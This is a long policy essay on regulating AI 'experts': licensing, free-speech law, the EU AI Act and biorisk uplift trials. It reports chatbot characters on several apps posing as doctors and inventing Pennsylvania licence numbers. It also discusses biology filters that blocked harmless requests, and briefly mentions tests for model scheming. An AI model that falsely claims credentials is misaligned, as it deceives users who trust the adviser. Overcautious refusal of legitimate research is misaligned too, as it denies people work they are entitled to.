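In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where people talk to AI characters, often written by other users. Some of these characters posed as licensed medical professionals. The state's case concerns the claim to hold a licence, so the state doesn't have to prove that a character gave bad medical advice.

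Pennsylvania can easily check such a claim against its own register of doctors, and can prove that a licence number is false without calling a medical expert. A false number can do harm even when the advice is sound, because it leads a patient to believe that someone has already checked the adviser. If a company objects on free-speech grounds, the state may also find a ban on false credentials easier to defend than a ban on advice.

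Other sites have the same problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test in which a reporter gave lists of symptoms to characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI and asked for a diagnosis. When the reporter asked for a Pennsylvania medical licence number, the characters on all five sites gave false ones.

On some of these sites, the reporter had to write the description that made the character a doctor. A person who does that presumably knows the doctor is fictional, but someone who finds another user's "psychiatrist" may not, even if the site displays a general warning that its characters aren't real. A sensible rule would require the company to block characters from claiming a real licence in both cases, since no honest user needs a plausible licence number.

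A law may not be enough to stop chatbots from claiming to be licensed health professionals. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from one. In April, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) still reported concerns about chatbots claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists.

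Even if the state wins, Character.AI could make its doctors say that they have no licence and then let them diagnose the same users.

### Practising law without a licence

American states let only licensed lawyers practise law, and many define practice broadly enough to include applying the law to one person's situation. Someone without a licence can publish a book about divorce, but may be committing a crime if they tell a particular woman which assets to claim from her husband.

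In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from a user's answers, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the state's legislature exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. A chatbot goes much further than that program did, because users can describe a dispute in their own words and get advice about it. A rule for form-filling software probably does not settle how to treat such advice.

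The best-known federal action on AI lawyers was about advertising claims, not whether AI may practise law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against DoNotPay for calling its service a robot lawyer. It alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. An FTC order finalised in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify customers who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

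DoNotPay can therefore keep selling its service, and could advertise it as equal to a lawyer if the service passed a good test. This gives the company a reason to measure quality. Pennsylvania's rule doesn't, because a false licence number would still be false however well the AI did on a test.

Private plaintiffs have sued directly over unlicensed practice, so far with little success. In 2023 MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, brought such a claim against DoNotPay. A federal judge dismissed the case because the firm couldn't show that DoNotPay had harmed it. Customers could show harm more easily, but few would sue over a small loss.

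Nippon Life, an insurer, brought a stronger case against OpenAI in March 2026. It had settled a disability claim with a woman who, according to its complaint, later consulted ChatGPT, dismissed her lawyer and tried to reopen the case with dozens of court filings. Nippon Life had to pay lawyers to answer them. Unlike ChatGPT, a licensed lawyer owes duties to the court as well as to the client, and a judge can punish one who files baseless motions. Licensing lawyers therefore protects courts and opponents from clients with bad cases, as well as protecting clients. But people may represent themselves in court, and if the court holds OpenAI responsible for what they file, the company may stop helping those with good cases too.

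### An AI law firm in England

England and Wales reserve much less work for lawyers. Anyone there may give legal advice for money, and only six activities require authorisation, including conducting litigation and appearing in court. A chatbot that explains a tenancy agreement needs no permission from a legal regulator, but Garfield.Law did because it takes its customers' claims to court.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield.Law as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It charged as little as £2 for a letter asking the debtor to pay. Many businesses would otherwise write off such debts, because a solicitor could easily cost more than the debtor owes.

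Named solicitors answer for everything the software produces, and the regulator did not treat the software itself as a solicitor. The firm must carry insurance, as other law firms do. The client must approve each step, and the software may not propose case law, since language models sometimes invent cases. The firm also had to satisfy the regulator that it would check the quality of the work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest.

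These conditions fit the product well. Debt claims are similar, a client can lose only a fairly small amount on each one, and the ban on case law prevents a known fault instead of relying on someone to catch it.

Checking is the difficult part, as it was in Utah. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and only samples later. The £2 price makes that change almost inevitable, because it would pay for only 36 seconds of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour. Once the firm checks only samples, clients depend more on the insurance and on Young's wish to keep his licence than on his reading of their letters.

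### Financial advisers

American law has never required an investment adviser to be human. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, those who give paid advice about securities must generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, and a company can register as easily as an individual. Companies offering automated advisers, often called robo-advisers, registered under the same rules. These services use customers' answers about their age, income and attitude to risk to choose and manage a portfolio for them.

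A registered investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must act in their best interest and disclose its conflicts of interest. The duty is the same whether a person or a program picks the investments. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff suggested ways robo-advisers could meet it, such as explaining what the algorithm does and following up when a customer's answers contradict one another.

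The SEC registers companies without testing their algorithms, and punishes violations after the product is on sale. Wealthfront told customers in a tax-saving programme that it would watch for trades that could cancel the tax benefit. Such trades occurred in at least 31% of the accounts, and Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty in 2018. Charles Schwab's companies paid $187 million in 2022. Their robo-adviser kept part of customers' money in cash, which earned money for Schwab. The companies' own data showed that this would lower customers' returns in most market conditions, but they hadn't disclosed it.

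The Schwab case shows that a test of competence can miss a conflict of interest. The software did what Schwab wanted, and its portfolios might have looked reasonable to an examiner who didn't know that Schwab profited from the cash in them. The same could happen with an AI doctor whose provider earns a fee from a drug company, or an AI lawyer that steers clients toward its owner's other services. A rule against undisclosed conflicts would be useful in any field where the customer can't judge the advice.

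The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 is less clear about general chatbots than about robo-advisers. It exempts publications that give every reader the same impersonal advice. ChatGPT can give personal advice about a user's savings, but OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. If giving such advice doesn't make OpenAI an investment adviser, then OpenAI doesn't owe its users the duty of loyalty that a robo-adviser owes its customers for similar advice.

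### Europe's list of uses

The European Union's AI Act mostly ignores professions and sorts AI systems by what people use them for. Article 5 bans some uses outright, whoever the user is and however well the system works. Since February 2025 nobody may, among other things:

- manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm
- score people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment
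- predict that someone will commit a crime only from a profile of their personality
- build facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infer workers' or students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Either amount would usually be far more than Illinois could collect for one violation.

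Emotion recognition shows how a ban on a purpose differs from a ban on a role. In Illinois, a therapist may not let AI detect a client's emotions. The EU bans it at work and in schools, where people have little power to refuse, but Article 5 allows an exception for treatment. The EU rule targets the danger more precisely, since the same software can help a patient and intimidate an employee.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. As with the drug-discovery program that designed toxic chemicals, better software would only do more harm, so no licence or supervising professional would help. The ban is easy to apply to an app that has no other use, but harder to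 apply to a general image generator, which can make the same images for a determined user although nobody sells it for that.

The act allows other risky uses on conditions. Its high-risk list includes software used to rank job applicants, assess whether people can get credit or decide which emergency patients to treat first. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, test accuracy and let humans oversee the system. For most uses on the list, providers assess their own compliance, which is a much weaker check than a licence.

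A system is usually on the list because an institution uses it to decide something about another person. Software is high-risk when it helps a judge interpret the law, but generally not when it helps a tenant write to a landlord. That makes sense for protecting people from institutions, but it doesn't assure the tenant that the letter is any good.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Until 2 December 2027, a company can sell software that ranks job applicants without meeting the act's high-risk requirements, though privacy and discrimination laws still apply.

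### Four methods and their gaps

A government can combine these methods, as California does when it protects medical titles and also reserves clinical functions to licensed people.

| Method | Example | When it works best | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the role | Illinois's therapy act | Mistakes can kill, and nobody sees the advice before the customer does | General chatbots, and apps that avoid the word "therapy"; people who can't find a human therapist |
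| Protect the title | Pennsylvania's suit; the FTC's order against DoNotPay | The claim is easy to check and customers rely on it | Bad advice from a product that claims no credentials |
| Require a responsible human or firm | Garfield.Law; registered robo-advisers | The possible loss is in money, and the firm can pay it | General chatbots that no firm registers for the role; mistakes that spot checks miss |
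| Ban the purpose | Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | The use is harmful even when the software works perfectly | Incompetent advice given for a lawful purpose; misuse of general tools |

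## Does freedom of speech limit what governments can forbid?

Lawyers and therapists sell mostly words, and many AI experts produce nothing else. In the United States, this gives the makers of AI experts a constitutional defence, because the First Amendment bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Other democracies also protect speech but let governments restrict it more. The European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, expressly allows restrictions that a democratic society needs to protect health or public safety. The question therefore arises mostly in the United States, where laws such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy could be challenged on free speech grounds.

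American judges review laws at three levels of strictness, and the choice of level often decides the case. Under rational-basis review, a law only has to be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim, and courts nearly always uphold it. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important aim and a law that doesn't restrict substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling aim and a law that fits it closely, and courts uphold few laws under it.

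For speech, the level of scrutiny depends on whether a law applies because of what people say. A city's ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. applies whatever people say, so it is content neutral and gets intermediate scrutiny. If the city banned only loudspeaker talks about taxes, the rule would be content based, and judges would normally apply strict scrutiny. A ban on criticising taxes would discriminate by viewpoint, and courts almost never uphold such laws.

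### From pregnancy centres to talk therapy

Some appeals courts used to let states regulate "professional speech" more freely than other speech. The Free Speech Center's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra (2018)* describes the case in which the Supreme Court rejected that idea. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many founded by opponents of abortion, to tell patients about state programmes that included abortion. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the centres would probably win their challenge, and that speech doesn't lose protection just because the speaker is a professional.

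The justices left two exceptions. A state may require professionals to disclose plain facts about their services, and it may regulate conduct even if that incidentally affects speech. A surgeon must explain the risks of an operation, for example, because operating without informed consent would be an assault. California had also made unlicensed centres announce, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no licence, but the justices found this too burdensome. A law that made chatbots recite a long warning in every conversation could fail for the same reason.

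A New York case about debt is closer to what chatbots do. Debt collection accounts for about a quarter of the lawsuits in the state's courts, and 70% to 90% of the people sued never appear, so they lose by default even if they owe nothing. The state offers a one-page form with boxes to tick, but one box is for "laches", a legal doctrine about unreasonable delay. A nonprofit called Upsolve wanted to train volunteers, including a pastor in the South Bronx, to give people free advice on which boxes to tick. Giving such individual advice without a license is a crime in New York.

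A trial judge blocked the state from enforcing the law against Upsolve, and the state appealed. In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, agreed that the law, as applied to the volunteers, regulates speech. But it held that the law is content neutral, because it covers advice to any particular client, whichever side the client is on. The court sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny.

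In March 2026 Judge Lewis Kaplan upheld the law, in an opinion that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) quotes at length. He noted that Upsolve may post its whole training guide online, including the advice on when to use each defence. But its volunteers may not apply the guide to one person's case, where people are most likely to rely on bad advice.

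A chatbot makes that distinction harder to draw, since anyone can upload the published guide and ask which boxes to tick. Still, if New York may require the pastor to have a license, it can probably require one for software that a company sells to do the pastor's job.

Upsolve has appealed again. On behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute, Berry and Greenberg (2026) argue in *Upsolve v. James* that the law is content based after all, because a volunteer may discuss how to manage a debt but not how the law applies to it. That's a good point. A licensing law can also fail even intermediate scrutiny, and the Second Circuit judges mention one that did in another appeals court in August 2025.

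The Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while expressly letting them offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, said this stopped her from helping those who wanted to change. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the law regulates speech based on viewpoint when applied to her talk therapy, and that the lower courts should have applied more rigorous scrutiny. They sent the case back without striking down the law, but with what SCOTUSblog called a strong hint that the ban would fail.

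Colorado had argued that therapy is a treatment, and therefore conduct. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied for the majority that "the First Amendment is no word game." But he distinguished Colorado's ban from licensing laws, which have traditionally regulated practitioners' qualifications rather than their opinions, and from malpractice suits, which require proof of injury. Justice Elena Kagan added that a law based on content but not viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought a state may ban a harmful treatment even if it consists of words.

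Illinois's act looks safer from a free-speech challenge than Colorado's, because it bars AI therapy whatever the AI advises. Its weakness is that it gives a chatbot no way to qualify for a licence. Kaplan upheld New York's law partly because anyone willing to meet the requirements can get one.

Courts would be more likely to strike down a law that told therapy chatbots which advice to give. Suppose a state let chatbots urge patients to keep taking antipsychotic drugs but forbade them to urge patients to stop. The rule might save lives, but it would favor one side of a question on which doctors sometimes disagree. After *Chiles*, a law that instead let injured patients sue would be more likely to survive a challenge.

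### Can a user and a chatbot have a relationship of trust?

Claudia Haupt, a law professor at Northeastern University, set out a well-known defence of regulating professional advice in *Professional Speech*, a 2016 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. She argues that everyone's opinion has an equal claim to a hearing in public debate, but a patient goes to a doctor for what the medical profession knows and has to trust the doctor to supply it. Licensing, malpractice law and duties of loyalty and confidentiality protect that trust. So a doctor may say foolish things about vaccines on television but not to a patient. By the same argument, the state shouldn't make doctors give advice that contradicts their profession's knowledge.

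The Supreme Court has refused to make professional speech a separate category, so Haupt's argument alone is not enough for a court to apply an easier test to a law. A state can still use it to help show that the law's aim is important.

Like patients, chatbot users disclose private facts, get advice about their own case and usually can't check it. But the company that runs the chatbot may owe them no duty of loyalty, and may tell them in its terms not to rely on the answers. If regulation applied only to companies that accepted a professional's duties, any company could avoid it by declining them.

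A better test comes from Justice Byron White's opinion in a 1985 case about investment newsletters. He thought the state could require a license for someone who personally takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client. Software that collects a customer's documents and prepares a tax return fits this description. A chatbot that answers one question about deductions is closer to a reference book.

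### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

All of this assumes that a chatbot's words count as speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, declined to assume this in a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. According to Courthouse News, Conway wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She let most of the case go ahead.

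Conway's ruling was narrow. She decided the point only "at this stage", as the Free Speech Center reports, and she let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, and that the alternative is to let the government decide what answers AI may give. That danger is real, because if chatbot output had no protection at all, a governor could forbid chatbots to mention a scandal.

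Courts can protect the speech rights of people who use AI without giving the software any rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The justices relied on the readers' rights, not the foreign government's. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect what people write with a language model, but not to treat the model itself as a speaker. At a panel held in September by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do to create a chatbot is expressive, but that not everything is speech.

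### The hydrogen bomb article

Even if AI output is speech, the government may be able to suppress some of it as too dangerous. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no access to classified documents, but under the Atomic Energy Act such information is secret as soon as it exists, whoever produces it. The government asked a federal judge to block the article's publication.

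Judges very rarely allow a prior restraint like this, an order that forbids speech in advance. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that it had to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The Wisconsin judge found that publishing the hydrogen bomb article met this standard and blocked it. Months later another newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case.

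This is a weak precedent because a trial judge made the ruling and no appeals court decided whether it was right. The case also concerned a single article that the judge could read, whereas nobody can read everything a model might write.

Congress took a different approach in a 1999 statute on explosives and weapons of mass destruction. It punishes anyone who teaches others to make such a weapon and intends the teaching to serve a federal crime of violence, or who teaches a particular person while knowing that this person intends such a crime. A chemistry teacher without that intent or knowledge commits no offence, and a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people normally has neither. But if its staff read a conversation in which a customer announced a plan to bomb a station, and they left the account open, the company would be much closer to breaking this law.

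Intent also mattered in a 1997 civil case, in which a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after the publisher conceded that it had meant to help criminals. A widow now suing OpenAI says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University, and that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She will probably find it harder to prove that OpenAI meant to help criminals.

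### Source code and model weights

In 1999 a federal appeals court held that Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, could publish the source code of his encryption program without an export licence. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licensing rule was a prior restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding precedent. In later cases, judges accepted that code can express ideas but let governments regulate what it does. One court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

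Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers read and discuss, but not the model's weights, because nobody expresses an idea by listing trillions of numbers. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. They say the Bernstein court denied object code protection, but the judges left that question open.

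A model's weights are a list of numbers that nobody reads, but so is a music file, and the First Amendment protects the song. Weights are more like a printing press than a song, because they produce whatever the user asks for. But the government can't freely restrict printing presses either. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

### Would a licence for models survive?

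Mark and Scher argue that Congress could require government approval before a company trains a model, sells access to it or releases its weights. If courts treated models as speech, the scheme would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to challenge a refusal in court, where the government would have to justify it. The Supreme Court developed several of these safeguards in a 1965 case about a state board that approved films. Mark and Scher add that many safety tests check for dangerous behaviour, such as scheming, rather than opinions, so judges may find them content neutral.

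They think the scheme could survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist organisations, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

They wrote six months before *Chiles*, and the ruling strengthens the case against their argument. An examiner who checks whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen is judging the model's words, and calling this a test of conduct no longer does much to defend it. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, already argues that *Chiles* stops legislators from treating limits on AI recommendations as rules about business conduct.

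Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have to explain why it should keep millions of lawful answers from the public to prevent a few dangerous ones, when it could require filters or check who the customers are. *Holder* gives the government only limited support. That case concerned help for particular terrorist groups, and people could still publish their own views on those groups, whereas a company that releases a model is addressing everyone.

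This objection is strong against a licence for a model that stays on the company's computers, where filters and customer checks can work, but weaker for open weights, where they mostly can't. Kagan's opinion also helps the government here, because a test for the ability to help make a pathogen favours no political or medical view, so judges have less reason to suspect censorship.

Requiring a licence for every training run above a certain size is probably content neutral, because the rule does not depend on the model's output, but it would hold back many harmless models. Requiring a licence only for models that give dangerous answers would restrict less speech, but judges are more likely to call that rule content based. The second rule seems better policy, and it could survive a court challenge if it covered only answers about weapons that can kill large numbers of people. The government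 would need test results showing that the model gives substantial help with such weapons and that weaker safeguards fail.

### Which rules are safest in court?

Rules against false claims are probably the safest from a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, so the FTC could stop DoNotPay from advertising an untested robot lawyer, and Pennsylvania has a good argument against chatbots that claim made-up medical licences. But it does protect some lies, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. A state's case will therefore be stronger when the false licence wins a customer's trust or money than when the user knowingly asked for a fictional doctor.

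Rules on conduct also seem likely to survive a free-speech challenge. A state can decide who may issue a prescription, file a lawsuit or move a client's money, even if software does it by sending text. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a registration requirement for the seller of a program that told customers when to trade. The seller had told customers to follow the signals mechanically, and the judges didn't consider such instructions protected speech. A state may therefore find it easier to require a license for an AI expert that acts for its customer than for one that only explains the options.

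A rule on sales can still violate freedom of speech, since books are protected even when they are sold. General duties to carry insurance, report accidents and compensate injured customers should be fairly safe from a free speech challenge. A licensing requirement for selling individual advice has a reasonable chance of surviving one if the state tests competence and licenses any qualified product, at least while the Upsolve ruling stands.

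Rules on content are the most vulnerable to free-speech challenges, even when hardly anyone defends the content. In July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. Mike Masnick, in a post on Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* page, condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. Minnesota could more easily defend a law against making or sharing fake nudes without the person's consent, but if it punished only users, the tools would stay on sale.

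## How can one tell that an expert capability is too dangerous to sell?

Almost any expertise can be used to hurt someone, so a regulator can't refuse every system that might help a criminal. It has to identify the few capabilities that would add a great deal of harm, preferably before the harm happens. An American regulator may also have to defend its choice in court.

### What makes a capability dangerous

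Advice on growing a contagious virus might help someone kill millions of people, which is far more harm than a burglar could do with advice on picking locks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives this potential scale of harm as one reason for the company's focus on biology. The other is that cheap DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the obstacles that used to stop attackers.

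The number of people who would misuse a system also matters. Far more people want to steal money than to start a pandemic. A system that helps thieves may therefore do more damage in most years than one that helps people start pandemics, but less in a year when someone succeeds in starting one.

Uplift is how much the system raises an attacker's chance of success. Researchers often give it as a ratio, which can mislead. One system might raise the chance from one in a million to five in a million, and another might raise it from 10% to 50%. Both are fivefold increases, but among 100 attackers the second system adds 40 successes and the first adds almost none.

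The uplift depends on what substitutes an attacker already has. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it because of its hacking ability. Within weeks, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it in the British government's cyberattack tests. Withholding a tool may not keep it scarce for long. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate biology tools that their developers have only partly published.

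Defenders sometimes benefit from the same capability. A company that finds a flaw in its software can fix it for every customer who installs the update. Defense is harder in biology. An attacker needs only one working virus, while defenders have to develop, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine, so the attacker would stay ahead for months even if both sides were equally skilled.

Whether an expert capability is too dangerous to sell depends partly on whether its release and the harm it could cause can be reversed. If a test shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, argues that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable in that case, if misuse is unlikely. This reasoning fails for open weights, because nobody can recall them. Irreversible harms such as deaths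 also call for more caution than harms that can be repaired, such as the theft of a deposit that a bank can refund.

Finally, overcautious filters would deprive honest researchers of useful help. In a laboratory test that OpenAI reported in *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), changes proposed by GPT-5 made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times more efficient. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because the filters were catching too many harmless ones. It still blocks dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

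### A formula and its weakest number

Three of these quantities give a rough estimate of the harm a system adds in a year:

added harm = would-be attackers × added chance of success × harm per success

An AI expert adds less to the chance that misuse succeeds when good substitutes for it exist, and each success does less harm when defences are good. The regulator can then compare the expected added harm with the value of legitimate use.

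Suppose that 100 people a year would try to use a hypothetical AI biologist to cause a pandemic, that a success would kill a million people, and that the system raises each attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000. The added harm is 100 × 0.00004 × 1,000,000 = 4,000 deaths a year on average. If the system also saves 3,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, the regulator should refuse it.

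But nobody knows the chance of success without the system to within a factor of ten. The table shows how the answer changes with that chance, and how it changes if the company adds a filter that stops 95% of the misuse but loses 10% of the medical benefit.

| Chance of success without the system | Added deaths, no filter | Net lives saved, no filter | Added deaths, with filter | Net lives saved, with filter |
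|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 400 | 2,600 | 20 | 2,680 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 | −1,000 | 200 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | −37,000 | 2,000 | 700 |

Selling the system with a filter saves lives in all three cases, whereas without one the decision depends entirely on the unknown number. The regulator would therefore do better to spend its time checking the filter than arguing about the baseline. But the filter has to work against people who are trying to get past it. If it stopped only half the misuse, the bottom row would show 20,000 added deaths against 2,700 lives saved.

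The formula also assumes that the system doesn't change how many people try. If an AI biologist made a pandemic look achievable and the number of attackers doubled to 200, the added harm in the middle row would rise from 4,000 deaths to 9,000.

An average of 4,000 deaths a year here means no deaths in most years and a million deaths in one year out of 250. Some people think a society should give up more to avoid such a disaster than to prevent 4,000 deaths every year, because it might not recover from the disaster. Whether it should is a value judgment that experiments can't settle.

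### Plans on paper

Experiments can measure uplift, or something close to it. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic reports that people with Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that they also did better than people with earlier models (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

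Older models had shown little effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, and the advantage was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND also found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model.

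A better plan helps an attacker only if they can carry it out. Graders can count the mistakes in a written plan, but they can't tell whether its author would have noticed and fixed them in a laboratory, or whether a flawless plan would have failed because its author contaminated the cells.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, and included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that stood in for a dangerous one. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials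 from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). This result surprised most experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. Their median prediction was that 27% would complete the tasks with AI and 12% without. The virologists overestimated both groups the most.

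With so few successes, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI, or raising it 2.6-fold. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The partial results look better for AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So the trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from 2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

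The study also made the attacker's job easier in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to handle all of this without attracting attention, but could take longer than eight weeks.

### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Many biologists think information was never the main obstacle. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. A written protocol doesn't convey what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show physical technique.

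Organisation may be an even bigger obstacle. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that well-funded state weapons programmes with trained scientists often struggled because their knowledge was spread across teams and didn't transfer easily. If this is right, better chatbot answers will add little to what a lone attacker can do until AI can also replace the colleagues the attacker lacks.

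Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply on behalf of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Learning to measure small volumes of liquid takes days with a teacher and weeks without one, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. Thousands of school and university students learn the easier skills every year, and Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only those skills.

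The laboratory results partly support them. Cell culture is supposed to depend heavily on learning from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it. In an earlier Anthropic pilot, all the participants also did surprisingly well on basic laboratory tasks, though there were only eight of them.

Bad advice also explains some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then join them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces, but only 12 (21%) made the right product. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41% succeeded.

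Sixty people in the group got as far as requesting materials. If the models had advised all 60 correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The null result from 2025 is therefore weaker evidence about current models than it seems.

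Both sides have a point. Novices managed cell culture more often than the researchers expected, but only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks, even with a free laboratory. The organisational argument is still largely untested, because everyone in these trials worked alone.

### Newer models and trained users

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. The study was small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tasks, and 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks. SecureBio found that leading models matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented steps in assembling viral DNA, but results were mixed on work that needed creativity (*How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly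 tasks*).

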